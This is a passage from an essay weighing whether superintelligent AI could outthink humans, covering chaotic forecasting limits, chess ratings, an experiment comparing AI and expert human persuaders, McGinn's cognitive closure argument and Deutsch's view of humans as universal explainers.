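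Chollet argues that most human ability is in books, tools and institutions, and that no individual mind, human or artificial, can outdo a civilization at improving AI. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself and in three days surpassed what people had learned about the game over many generations. One system can therefore sometimes overtake a civilization's accumulated knowledge, but Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside itself. By contrast, a new drug may take years to show its side effects, however intelligent the scientist studying it is.

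Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience and is limited by physics. He objected to treating a limit as reassuring, a mistake he calls "bounded, therefore harmless". His example is a supernova, whose heat is finite but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit. The same objection applies to Chollet's analogy of the rounder ball. Even if intelligence has an optimum, Chollet still has to show that humans are near it and that the remaining distance is unimportant.

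Towell's main criticism is that although a notebook lets someone store 500 variables, they can still keep only about seven in mind together, so they can't see a pattern that involves all 500. This is too strong. Suppose a light is wired to 500 switches, and pressing any of them turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. If the light starts off, knowing how many times each of 499 switches has been pressed gives no information about whether it is on now. But a person can work out the answer by going through the full list and remembering only whether the total so far is odd or even.

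But discovering a rule is often much harder than applying it, and here Towell has a better case. Scientists tried for decades to predict the shapes of proteins, which depend on many interacting parts, and they had supercomputers to help. The AI system AlphaFold then did far better, which is at least evidence that the tools Chollet has in mind had not made up for everything that human brains lack.

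### A limit on prediction

The growing measurement errors that keep meteorologists from forecasting far ahead would limit even a perfect mind. In a chaotic system such as the weather, these errors grow by a constant factor in each period. Suppose that errors double every two days, that the first measurement is wrong by an amount e, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches L. Then the forecast lasts for

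2 × log₂(L/e) days.

Halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days. Making the measurements ten times as precise extends it by 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days, and making them a thousand times as precise extends it by about 20 days. Extending it by a year would take 182.5 halvings, which means reducing the error by a factor of about 10^55. An error of one kilometre would have to shrink to 10^(−52) metres, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus.

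Greater intelligence would not change this arithmetic. A smarter mind could make better use of the same measurements and build better instruments, but each further improvement would extend the forecast by less than the effort involved suggests. So some predictions will be out of reach for both humans and superintelligences. If a superintelligence claimed to know whether it would rain on a particular afternoon ten years from now, people would have good reason not to believe it.

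This limit is narrower than it may look. Climate scientists can estimate the average rainfall of a future decade without knowing the weather on any day in it. Controlling a system can also be easier than predicting it. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will fall, but a child can keep it upright by moving a hand underneath it to correct each small error. A machine could steer a system toward a particular outcome in the same way, by watching what happens and responding quickly.

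### Chess and the human range

The writer Kevin Kelly objects to the idea of superhuman AI partly on the grounds that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the related point that intelligence can't grow exponentially, as in an "intelligence explosion", unless all minds can be ranked on a single scale.

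This is a good objection to the idea of an AI with an IQ of 10,000. It's less of a problem for superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, since a system far ahead of the best humans in nearly every task would be superhuman even if no one could combine its results into one score. AI systems are ahead of people in some tasks and behind in others, so it makes more sense to compare them task by task.

Chess has the longest record and a good numerical scale. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

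expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference/400)).

In chess, a rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91 percent. The highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, and the best engines have reached 3,643. That 761-point lead gives the engine an expected score of 98.8 percent, so the top-rated human might draw two or three games out of 100 and lose the rest. These figures are approximate because engines mostly play other engines, so their ratings aren't strictly on the same scale as human ones.

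Chess has a ceiling too, since one perfect player can't beat another from a drawn position. But that ceiling is far above the best humans. Engines have gained more than 700 rating points beyond about 2,900, where they should have slowed down if the human level were a natural stopping point.

AI passed through the range of human ability much faster in some tasks than in others. In chess, it took about 40 years to get from the first programs that could play a full game to Deep Blue's victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, AlphaGo Zero went from beginner to superhuman in three days of training, though its developers could build on decades of earlier work. Persuasion took a few years. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 debating system that could not match professional debaters and a 2023 review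 in which AI was no more persuasive than people on average. More recent studies suggested that chatbots were matching or beating ordinary online workers, and in the paper's own experiments they beat experts.

A program trained only to imitate human moves or writing may stall near the human level, because its training doesn't directly reward doing better than its examples. AlphaGo Zero avoided this because it used no human games and learned from winning and losing. Google DeepMind assumes in its safety planning that AI will not stop at the human level. The chess and Go results fit that assumption, but they don't show that AI can exceed humans by as much in every task.

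### Are most tasks like chess?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that most tasks have much less. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, lists three kinds of limit on human ability and gives an example of each. Chess has a computational limit, so a machine that calculates more can play much better. Writing has an intrinsic limit, which suggests that even an ideal writer might not be far ahead of the best human ones. Medical research has a limit of knowledge, because nobody can reason their way to facts that no experiment has yet revealed. He concludes that "most tasks aren't like chess". (Mathematics, where AI systems have recently proved new theorems, seems to be more like chess than like medicine.)

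On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in a 2025 essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Forecasting shows why they might expect so little room. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could get, a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. One common score for forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On average, a forecast of 70 percent will score 0.21, and a forecast of 60 percent will score 0.22. Someone who knows nothing and says 50 percent will score 0.25. So a good human forecaster who says 60 percent may already have most of the available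 advantage, and a superintelligence with the same evidence would improve on that score by only 0.01. It could do much better only if it found evidence that the human had missed.

In 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. That is evidence against trained forecasters having a secure lead. But a single tournament has a limited number of questions, and the winner of a large contest has usually been lucky as well as good. The tournament also didn't test the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor described, between AI and teams of trained people using tools.

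Teams don't always beat individuals. Yudkowsky recalls that Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online, guided by four chess masters. But forecasts are easier to combine than chess moves because probabilities, unlike plans for an attack, can be averaged. Averaging cancels many of the forecasters' individual errors, so a strong team could be considerably harder to beat than its best member.

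### What happened when AI competed with expert persuaders

The evidence on persuasion is much more extensive. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change that persuasion hadn't caused.

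The researchers made an unusual effort to give the humans a good chance. They ran a separate tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete with the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to do research. The top performers in these groups could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in opinion in percentage points, relative to the control group.

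| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift by humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues provided a week early | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the averages hid a few brilliant people who were more persuasive than the AI. They estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and in their main analysis none was above the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed the stance, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

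The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one percentage point, which could have been chance, and the AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to about the debaters' message length and speed, and it then tied with the coached debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasiveness. Accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones, and people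 mostly could not tell when their partner got facts wrong.

This result fits Chollet's distinction between intelligence and speed well. Each of the AI's messages was about as persuasive as one from a well-prepared expert, and nothing suggests that it found kinds of argument that humans couldn't produce. It still won because the contest rewarded whoever could supply more information in a few minutes. In Narayanan's terms, persuasion by text turned out to have a large computational limit, which makes it more like chess than he and Kapoor expected.

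The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation with an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, although they normally worked under quite different conditions.

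The effects faded over the following months. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Perhaps even a superhuman persuader can't have much lasting effect in a single conversation, though the study didn't test the effect of many conversations.

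### What is left of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The study doesn't strictly refute their prediction about persuasion. Changing someone's view of a policy isn't the same as getting them to act against their own interests, and most people who give 20 pence to a children's charity probably don't think they have been harmed. The study also covered only text conversations between strangers. A trusted friend, or an experienced negotiator in the same room, might do better than the debaters did.

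We also don't know how the AI compares with people who use tools. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing while they waited for a reply. Both rules made the comparison cleaner but slowed people down. A debater with a folder of prepared paragraphs could have made many more claims in the same time. Since the AI's lead disappeared at human speed, even prepared paragraphs might have removed much of it.

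The prediction is less informative if the tool is a chatbot, because a person who forwards everything the chatbot writes will be as persuasive as the chatbot, whatever their own ability. Test results would support Narayanan and Kapoor only if people with an AI did clearly better than the same AI working alone.

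## Are there truths that human minds are closed to?

The claim that some truths are permanently beyond human understanding comes from the philosophy of mind. Losing to a machine at chess or persuasion doesn't show that such truths exist. A well-known defence of the claim is McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn asks how a brain made of cells that feel nothing can produce conscious experience. He thinks that an ordinary scientific explanation exists, but that humans can never understand it.

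### McGinn's argument

McGinn defines cognitive closure as follows: a type of mind is closed to a property when none of its ways of forming concepts could ever lead it to grasp that property. Minds are biological products and come in different kinds, so a monkey may be able to grasp what a rat can't, and a human what a monkey can't. A property can be real even if some minds can't grasp it, as electrons are even though monkeys presumably can't think about them.

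His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness. Call this property P. The alternative would be a miracle.
2. Humans, like other animals, have particular ways of forming concepts, and nothing guarantees that these lead to every property there is.
3. People could find P only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
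4. Examining experience won't reveal P, because introspection shows people what they feel and not how the feeling depends on the brain.
5. Looking at the brain won't reveal P either. The senses present things laid out in space, and no arrangement of parts in space seems able to explain why there is any experience.
6. People can't infer P from what they observe in the brain, because physical concepts are all they need to explain physical observations.
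7. So human minds are closed to P.

McGinn argues that a mind can notice a problem and still be closed to its solution. He imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought ours were. It could observe that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, but this ordinary fact would puzzle it forever because it could never think about atoms. McGinn believes we are in the same position with consciousness, which may be quite simple and only seem eerie to us.

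McGinn also uses the example of bats, which find their way by echolocation. People can't imagine what this feels like. A general theory of how brains produce experience would cover bats, and McGinn thinks anyone who understood it would know what echolocation is like. Since people can't know that, he concludes that they can't understand the theory. This seems to assume too much. A theory might explain which features of a bat's brain produce its experience, and how that experience changes as a moth gets closer, without giving the reader the experience itself.

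The weakest part of the main argument is the claim that people can't infer P from what they observe. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, points out that physicists have concepts, such as energy and spin, that they didn't get by imagining smaller versions of things they could see. McGinn accepts that people can form concepts more freely than that, but he insists that purely physical data will never give them a reason to introduce P. But scientists also have other data, because they can ask a patient what she feels while they scan her brain, and look for a theory that explains both the scan and her answer. Bevandić (2017), in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, asks whether the separate failures of introspection and perception imply that the knowledge is impossible. A defender of McGinn could reply that combining the two would produce only a list of which brain states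 go with which feelings, which may be true but needs its own argument.

### Would more intelligence help?

If McGinn is right, being smarter wouldn't be enough to understand consciousness. He says our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still fail, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He calls a problem relatively closed if some minds could solve it and others couldn't, as with arithmetic, which we can do and armadillos can't. A problem is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. A mind that understood consciousness might have to think about brains and feelings the way we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. He wouldn't be surprised if no such mind were possible, in which case a superintelligence couldn't understand consciousness either.

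McGinn's later essay *Limits of Intelligence* goes further and argues that intelligence has an upper limit, which humans have nearly reached. He guesses that we are about nine tenths of the way there. His reason is that reality is like checkers, where there is only so much to know and a player can get only so good. He also includes chess among the subjects that leave no room for gigantic differences in ability. But chess is a poor example for him, because engines are far ahead of the best human players. Almost anyone can learn the rules in an afternoon and still have nearly all of the skill left to acquire. The essay does show that someone can consistently believe in permanent mysteries without believing that vastly superior minds are possible.

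### Chomsky's mysteries and Fodor's bricks

McGinn credits his general picture of the mind to the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which humans could in principle solve, and mysteries, which they couldn't. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) gives heredity as an example of a problem. Nobody knew the mechanism until Crick and Watson worked out the structure of DNA, but humans were always capable of understanding it.

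Chomsky expects there to be mysteries, by analogy with language. He holds that children are born with a grammar that lets them learn any human language from limited evidence but would prevent them from learning other possible languages in the same way. If people can do science because of a similar inborn faculty, it will probably suit them to some true theories and not to others. Scientists from another planet might find some of those other theories easy.

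Fodor's version is more abstract. A brick lacks the relevant internal structure and learns nothing. Anything that does learn must start with some structure, and that structure will restrict what it can believe. Vlerick reads Fodor as concluding that some important truths are unthinkable for us. Pérez reads him more cautiously, as denying only that we can explain certain mental processes in computational terms. In a remark that Vlerick quotes, Fodor says only that we have no guarantee of being able to form the concepts that true science requires.

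Vlerick objects that a mind that lacks one way of representing a thing may still be able to represent it in another. He compares a creature that locates points by coordinates with one that uses grids within grids. For a simpler version, suppose one creature describes positions on a metre stick with decimals, while another can say only which half of the stick a mark is in, then which half of that half, and so on. The second creature could never think "0.625 metres", but ten of its answers would locate the mark to within a millimetre.

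So a restriction on how we think doesn't have to hide anything from us, but some restrictions would. If the second creature had to stop after one answer, it couldn't tell a mark at 0.6 metres from one at 0.9. Vlerick accepts that human minds may be closed to something. He only denies that this follows from their fixed biological makeup.

### Does it matter that people can ask the question?

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel think McGinn's analogy fails because monkeys don't wonder about electrons, whereas humans can state the problem of consciousness perfectly well. Bevandić explains Kriegel's argument with the question "What is John's weight?" A person who understands it may not know what John weighs, but will know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and that "yes" wouldn't. Kriegel holds that understanding a question always involves understanding its possible answers. If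 so, anyone who fully understands a problem can also understand what would solve it.

Dennett reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a library that contains every possible book. In a passage quoted in Demircioglu's *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (2016), he says that one of these books must be the best short account of consciousness in simple English sentences. If people can understand every sentence in the book, he asks, why couldn't they understand the whole?

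Kriegel's example is unusually easy because all the possible answers have the same form. "How" and "why" questions often give no clue about what concepts the answer will need. A five-year-old can ask why the Moon doesn't fall down and be unable to follow the answer for years. Children grow up, but the dispute is about whether adults can always come to understand the answers to their own questions. Dennett's argument has a different gap. There may well be a best book in English about consciousness, but it will still leave consciousness unexplained if English speakers can't form the concept of P.

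Demircioglu defends the analogy by separating two kinds of closure. In the linguistic kind, an animal can't grasp something because it can't understand questions about it. In the non-linguistic kind, the animal couldn't grasp it even if it understood the questions. For example, a colour-blind monkey that learned to talk could ask what red looks like, but asking wouldn't show it red. Likewise, people who think we can never know what it is like to be a bat still understand the question. Demircioglu is even willing to grant that humans can ask about any property, since "What is the thing that physicists call space-time?" counts as a question about space-time. But if asking is that easy, being able to ask hardly guarantees that we could understand the answer.

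This reply works only if a person who has never seen red is missing a truth. Dennett denies that seeing a colour for the first time teaches anyone a new fact. Vlerick describes a colour-blind man who learns which objects are red by asking his wife, and who can then sort them correctly. He lacks an experience, but it isn't obvious that he couldn't learn every fact about red objects. Demircioglu also claims fairly little for the analogy. He compares it with inferring that there might be life on other planets because they resemble Earth in some ways. The resemblance makes the idea worth taking seriously but doesn't show that it is true.

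There may also be questions that humans can't ask. McGinn, in *Interrogative Closure*, suggests that we might lack the concepts to formulate them, just as most animals presumably lack the concepts for many of ours. Kriegel's argument wouldn't apply to such questions, and he says we can't presume that an evolved mind is free of all permanent ignorance. So even if he and Dennett are right, some truths could still be closed to us, and we wouldn't know what they were.

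### Having a true theory and finding it satisfying

The most useful objection to McGinn, raised in The Conversation, is that never finding a true theory is different from never making sense of it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) apply this objection to his argument in detail in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. A theory can make sense to people and still be false, like Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth. Vlerick and Boudry argue that people could also have a true theory that never made sense to them, and that McGinn overlooks this. He concludes that the true theory of how the brain and mind are linked is out of reach because the link feels so baffling. Vlerick and Boudry say he has shown, at most, that people would find the theory baffling if they had it.

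Infinity, which they mention as an example, is a good test of the distinction. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Mathematicians count two collections as equal in size when their members can be paired with none left over, and each whole number can be paired with its double, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on. Someone can follow every step of this and still feel that there must be fewer even numbers. That person has no intuition for the result but can still use, check and explain it, so the truth is not closed to them.

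Suppose neuroscientists had a table that correctly stated which experience goes with each brain state. They could use it and check it against what people report, but it wouldn't explain why any brain state feels like anything. McGinn defines P as the property that explains this link, so the table wouldn't prove him wrong. Vlerick and Boudry show that people can do without intuition, but not that they can always get an explanation, which is what McGinn says we can't have.

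Their criticism is fair to part of McGinn's argument. He relies on what feels satisfying when he invites readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. But his claim that physical data could never lead us to P is about which concepts people can form, and the point about energy and spin answers that claim better.

McGinn considered whether we might already have the explanation and not recognise it. He thought that if God gave us P, we would no longer be baffled. The example of the even numbers gives some reason to doubt this, since people can have a complete explanation and still be baffled by it.

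### Why can't a monkey understand electrons?

McGinn offers no experiments on monkeys, and the strength of his analogy depends on why monkeys can't understand some things that humans can. Some psychologists argue that humans have a kind of thinking that other animals lack. Others argue that humans think in much the same way as other animals but can handle far more information at once.

It is hard to tell from failures alone which of the two views is right. Suppose a monkey sees a pair of identical shapes, then gets a reward for choosing another identical pair over a mismatched one. The new pairs contain none of the original shapes, so the monkey has to notice that the shapes in both identical pairs are related in the same way. If it fails, it may be unable to think about a relation that two pairs share. Or it may be able to do so in simpler cases, but lose track when it has to remember several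 shapes and compare the relation within each pair.

If people differ from monkeys only in mental capacity, a mind with far more capacity than ours might be as far ahead of us as we are of monkeys. We would have no reason to think that the gains from added capacity stop with us. But limits on capacity are the easiest to get around. McGinn, in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, counts our small short-term memory and our trouble with complicated sentences as forms of closure. Most people can't follow "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" on first hearing, for example. With a pencil, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse and the mouse escaped, which is everything a mind with a larger working memory would understand from the sentence at once.

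Pencil and paper help less with discovering a pattern than with applying one. A person might verify each part of a larger mind's discovery without ever seeing how the parts fit together. On the capacity view, then, people would most likely fall short of such a mind in explaining and intuiting, and do best at checking.

If the difference is one of kind, a machine with a million times our working memory but only our ways of thinking would just do more of what we already do, and do it faster. To have thoughts that were closed to us in McGinn's sense, it would need an ability that we lack. The monkey's case shows that minds have gained such an ability once, but not whether there is another to gain. The physicist David Deutsch holds that there isn't, because people can already understand anything that can be explained.

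A third possibility is that the main difference is social. Vlerick cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks that human culture depends on our ability to infer what others are thinking, and Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, who credit our success to learning from others more than to innate intelligence. On this view, comparing a monkey with a physicist is misleading because the physicist draws on centuries of other people's work. A human who grew up alone on an island wouldn't discover electrons either. The monkey's failure would then be weaker evidence about what a single brain can grasp, though we would still need to explain why monkeys haven't built up a physics of their own.

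### What could count as evidence?

Nobody can give an example of a truth that no human can understand, because anyone who could explain the example would understand it. But if even one person understood a particular theory, that would show that human minds are not closed to it. People could still dispute whether that person had really understood it. According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn thinks that philosophers who claim to understand the mind-body link are deluded. To test his claim, people would have to agree beforehand on what an explanation of consciousness must do.

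As McGinn admits, a long record of failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that humans can never solve it. The philosopher John Locke thought that the true science of matter was forever beyond us, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. Vlerick adds that Kant believed people could think of space and time only as absolute. Before Einstein, someone could have used Kant's view to argue that no human would ever discover relativity.

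Vlerick describes McGinn's theory of how people form concepts. It holds that we understand things by breaking them into basic elements that combine according to rules, as words combine into sentences, and that consciousness can't be broken up in this way. Vlerick replies that climate science and epidemiology don't seem to fit this pattern. He also argues that a theory of the unaided mind isn't enough, because McGinn would have to show that no possible tool could get around the limit. Pérez asks why people could form new concepts for physics and linguistics but not for the mind. McGinn's theory would be more convincing if it had correctly predicted which unsolved problems scientists would go on to solve and which they would not.

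How progress stops might also help show whether closure is the cause. *The end of inquiry?* asks whether reaching the limits of science would feel like hitting a brick wall or getting stuck in a swamp. If every subject slowed down gradually, the most likely causes would be the rising cost of experiments and the growing amount each scientist has to learn. If one subject stayed stuck for centuries while related subjects kept advancing, closure would be a more plausible explanation.

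The strongest indirect evidence would come from a mind that got past the limit. Suppose a machine had a theory whose surprising predictions kept coming true, and other machines could learn the theory, but talented people failed to understand it after years of lessons with any tools they liked. Bad lessons could explain the failure, but if the same teachers had succeeded with other theories that were just as long and complicated, the trouble would probably lie in the kind of concept involved. McGinn should expect this, since he thinks the true theory of consciousness is probably simpler than many theories people already understand. The case for closure would get stronger with each class that failed, though a single student who understood the theory would overturn it.

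## Can language, culture and tools extend human understanding without limit?

Deutsch thinks no truth is closed to humans in the way McGinn describes. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, a superintelligence could stay far ahead of us for a long time, but it could never have an explanation we were incapable of understanding.

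Deutsch's argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) has one part about hardware and one about software, and it starts from the claim that all thinking is computation. A computer is universal if its basic operations can be combined to perform every other computation. The single operation "not both" is enough. It takes two yes-or-no inputs and gives "no" only when both are "yes". Feeding it the same input twice reverses that input, which gives "not". Reversing its output gives "and". Engineers can build addition from these, then multiplication, and eventually anything else a computer does.

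Any universal computer can run the same programs as any other, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that human brains are universal, so they can run any program that an AI can. Technology can make up for differences in speed and memory. People have extended their memories with writing for thousands of years, and if someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

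The software part is about explanations. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought knowledge grows when people guess at an explanation and then criticise the guess. He concludes that every thinking being, biological or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally this way. Fourmilab's review of the book compares the human mind with a number system. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but our ten digits can write any number, so no later system could write more of them. Deutsch thinks our ancestors made a similar leap to universality when they began to create explanations. If so, an AI would have no higher level to reach and could outdo us only in speed and memory.

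The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that parts of reality may be to humans what quantum theory is to chimpanzees. Deutsch replies in the book that a realm only superhumans could explain is no better than a supernatural one. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in an interview, *David Deutsch*, why he rejects the idea that some problems are insoluble, Deutsch answered that anyone who believes in such a limit has to explain why it exists, as mathematicians do when they prove that a proposition is undecidable. That is a reasonable demand, and McGinn at least tries to meet it. But the lack of a good explanation for a limit doesn't show that there is no limit. Deutsch told Patel that his own view is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong.

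### Running a program is not understanding it

The most disputable step is from being able to run every program to being able to understand every explanation. A person who carried out a superintelligent program by hand might have no idea what the output meant. Deutsch agrees that following a program isn't enough to understand it. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview by the Dutch research organisation TNO, he says that a program that beats the world chess champion can't write a book about how it won, because it doesn't know what it has done.

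People can also understand things they haven't computed. The number 2^1,000,000 has 301,030 digits, so working it out by hand would be impractical. But the last digits of the powers of two repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and a million is divisible by four, so its last digit must be 6.

Deutsch told Patel that an ape could probably have a fully human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. So he thinks an ape's brain is probably good enough hardware for understanding quantum theory, yet no ape understands it. By his own account, good enough hardware doesn't make something a universal explainer, so his conclusion depends on human software having already reached the highest level.

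The comparison with number systems doesn't show that guessing and criticising will reach every explanation. We can prove that ten digits are enough to write any whole number, because repeatedly dividing the number by ten gives its digits as remainders. Nobody has a similar proof for guessing and criticising.

Patel suggested that there may be levels in between. A cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle seems to have guessed how the door works and tested its guess. If cats have a limited form of creativity, humans might have a less limited form that still falls short of universality. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for dealing with branches and undergrowth, which happens to work on door handles too. He added that cats can't tell stories, and that storytelling is the same kind of activity as explaining. Even if he is right about cats, that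 doesn't rule out degrees of creativity.

Deutsch also replies that people could add whatever they lacked. If someone were born without the part of the brain responsible for mathematical insight, an artificial device could send the same signals. Allowing such additions makes the claim much weaker. If a human with an AI's abilities built into their brain counts as a human who understands what the AI knows, then an ape with a human mind built into its brain counts as an ape that understands quantum theory. A pencil barely changes how its user thinks, but the more an implant changes their thinking, the less its success shows about what people can understand now.

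SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that in 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Deutsch whether a future model would count as generally intelligent if it worked out quantum gravity and explained its reasoning, and Deutsch said it would. This test could identify a mind like ours, but not one above ours. If the model's theory worked and nobody could follow its explanation, the judges wouldn't know whether the model had explained it badly or they were unable to understand it.

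### If everyone is a universal explainer, why do people differ so much?

Patel said that about 21 to 24 percent of Americans were in the lowest group in a national literacy survey and couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that so large a group can't all have defective brains, so what holds them back must be what they have learned and what they want. An acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study it, while some of his relatives who had to migrate quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

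Patel found it strange that people would choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs, just as they would if they were less able. He also cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at 0.8, which he said is about what you'd get by testing the same person on different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unidentified trait that makes adults treat them similarly, and that this treatment determines their IQ.

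Deutsch's explanation of the twins could be right, but it's a poor one by his own standards. According to Fourmilab, he holds that almost any small change would ruin a good explanation. His would work equally well with any trait and any kind of treatment. It seems simpler to suppose that genes affect how well brains work.

The twin evidence is still compatible with universality, because genes might affect IQ mainly through speed and memory, which Deutsch allows to vary. But it casts doubt on his belief that such differences hardly matter unless someone has a brain defect or has used up all their capacity. If ordinary differences in speed and memory help determine who ever learns quantum computing, a much larger gap between people and an AI could mean that almost no one lives long enough to learn what it knows, even though they could understand it in principle.

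### What speed and memory can do

One very long proof shows what extra speed and memory would and wouldn't give us. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

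There are 2^7825 ways to colour 7,825 numbers red or blue, a figure with 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them all. But each choice forces others. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue, and if 12 is blue as well, 13 has to be red. The program divided the problem into a million cases, divided those again into billions of smaller ones, and found that every one led to a contradiction. This took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes.

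Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The unbearable slowness of being*, estimate that people process about 10 bits of information per second, although their senses take in about a billion. The preprint of their paper uses the example of a good typist, who types 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters per word. English is predictable (a reader who sees a "q", for instance, expects a "u"), so each character carries only about one bit of information, and the typist handles about 10 bits a second.

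The proof contains 200 × 10¹² × 8 = 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. At 10 bits a second, reading it would take 1.6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about five million years.

This is only a rough figure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the estimate of 10 bits a second is in dispute and that people read at 28 to 45 bits a second, which would cut the time to between one and two million years. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister's rate counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task. For the typist, that includes which key they press but not how hard, so the rate doesn't measure everything that goes on in a brain. Deutsch also thinks the brain does some of its work in parallel, and he told TNO that he doubted even 50 bits a second was high enough.

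The size of the file is an even less reliable measure. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second version of the proof that grew from 175 to 389 terabytes when the researchers rewrote it in a more detailed format. Heule and colleagues compressed their version to 14 terabytes, which would take about 350,000 years to read at 10 bits a second. They also published a 68-gigabyte file from which a computer can rebuild the whole proof, and which would take 1,700 years to read at the same rate.

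If Deutsch's technology made someone's mind a million times faster, they could read all 200 terabytes in about five years, and no single step would be hard to follow. But they might still not know why the theorem is true. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

The last step has a short explanation. 7,825 is the largest member of two triples, one with 5,180 and 5,865, and the other with 625 and 7,800. In every successful colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the first pair is all one colour and the second pair is all the other. So whichever colour we give 7,825, it completes a triple of that colour. Anyone can understand this in a minute or two, but the only known explanation of why those four numbers must have those colours is an enormous computer search.

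Heule and colleagues ask whether the theorem also has a proof that people could read. If it does, more speed would not solve the fast reader's problem, because somebody still has to think of that proof. If no such proof exists, Deutsch could still be right, because he claims only that people can understand whatever can be explained, and a superintelligence might have no better explanation than we do.

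Deutsch says in an email interview with Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that nothing "worth understanding" will remain a mystery forever. That qualification makes his claim very hard to test, because he could always say that a theorem with no short proof wasn't worth understanding.

### Culture can improve things that nobody understands

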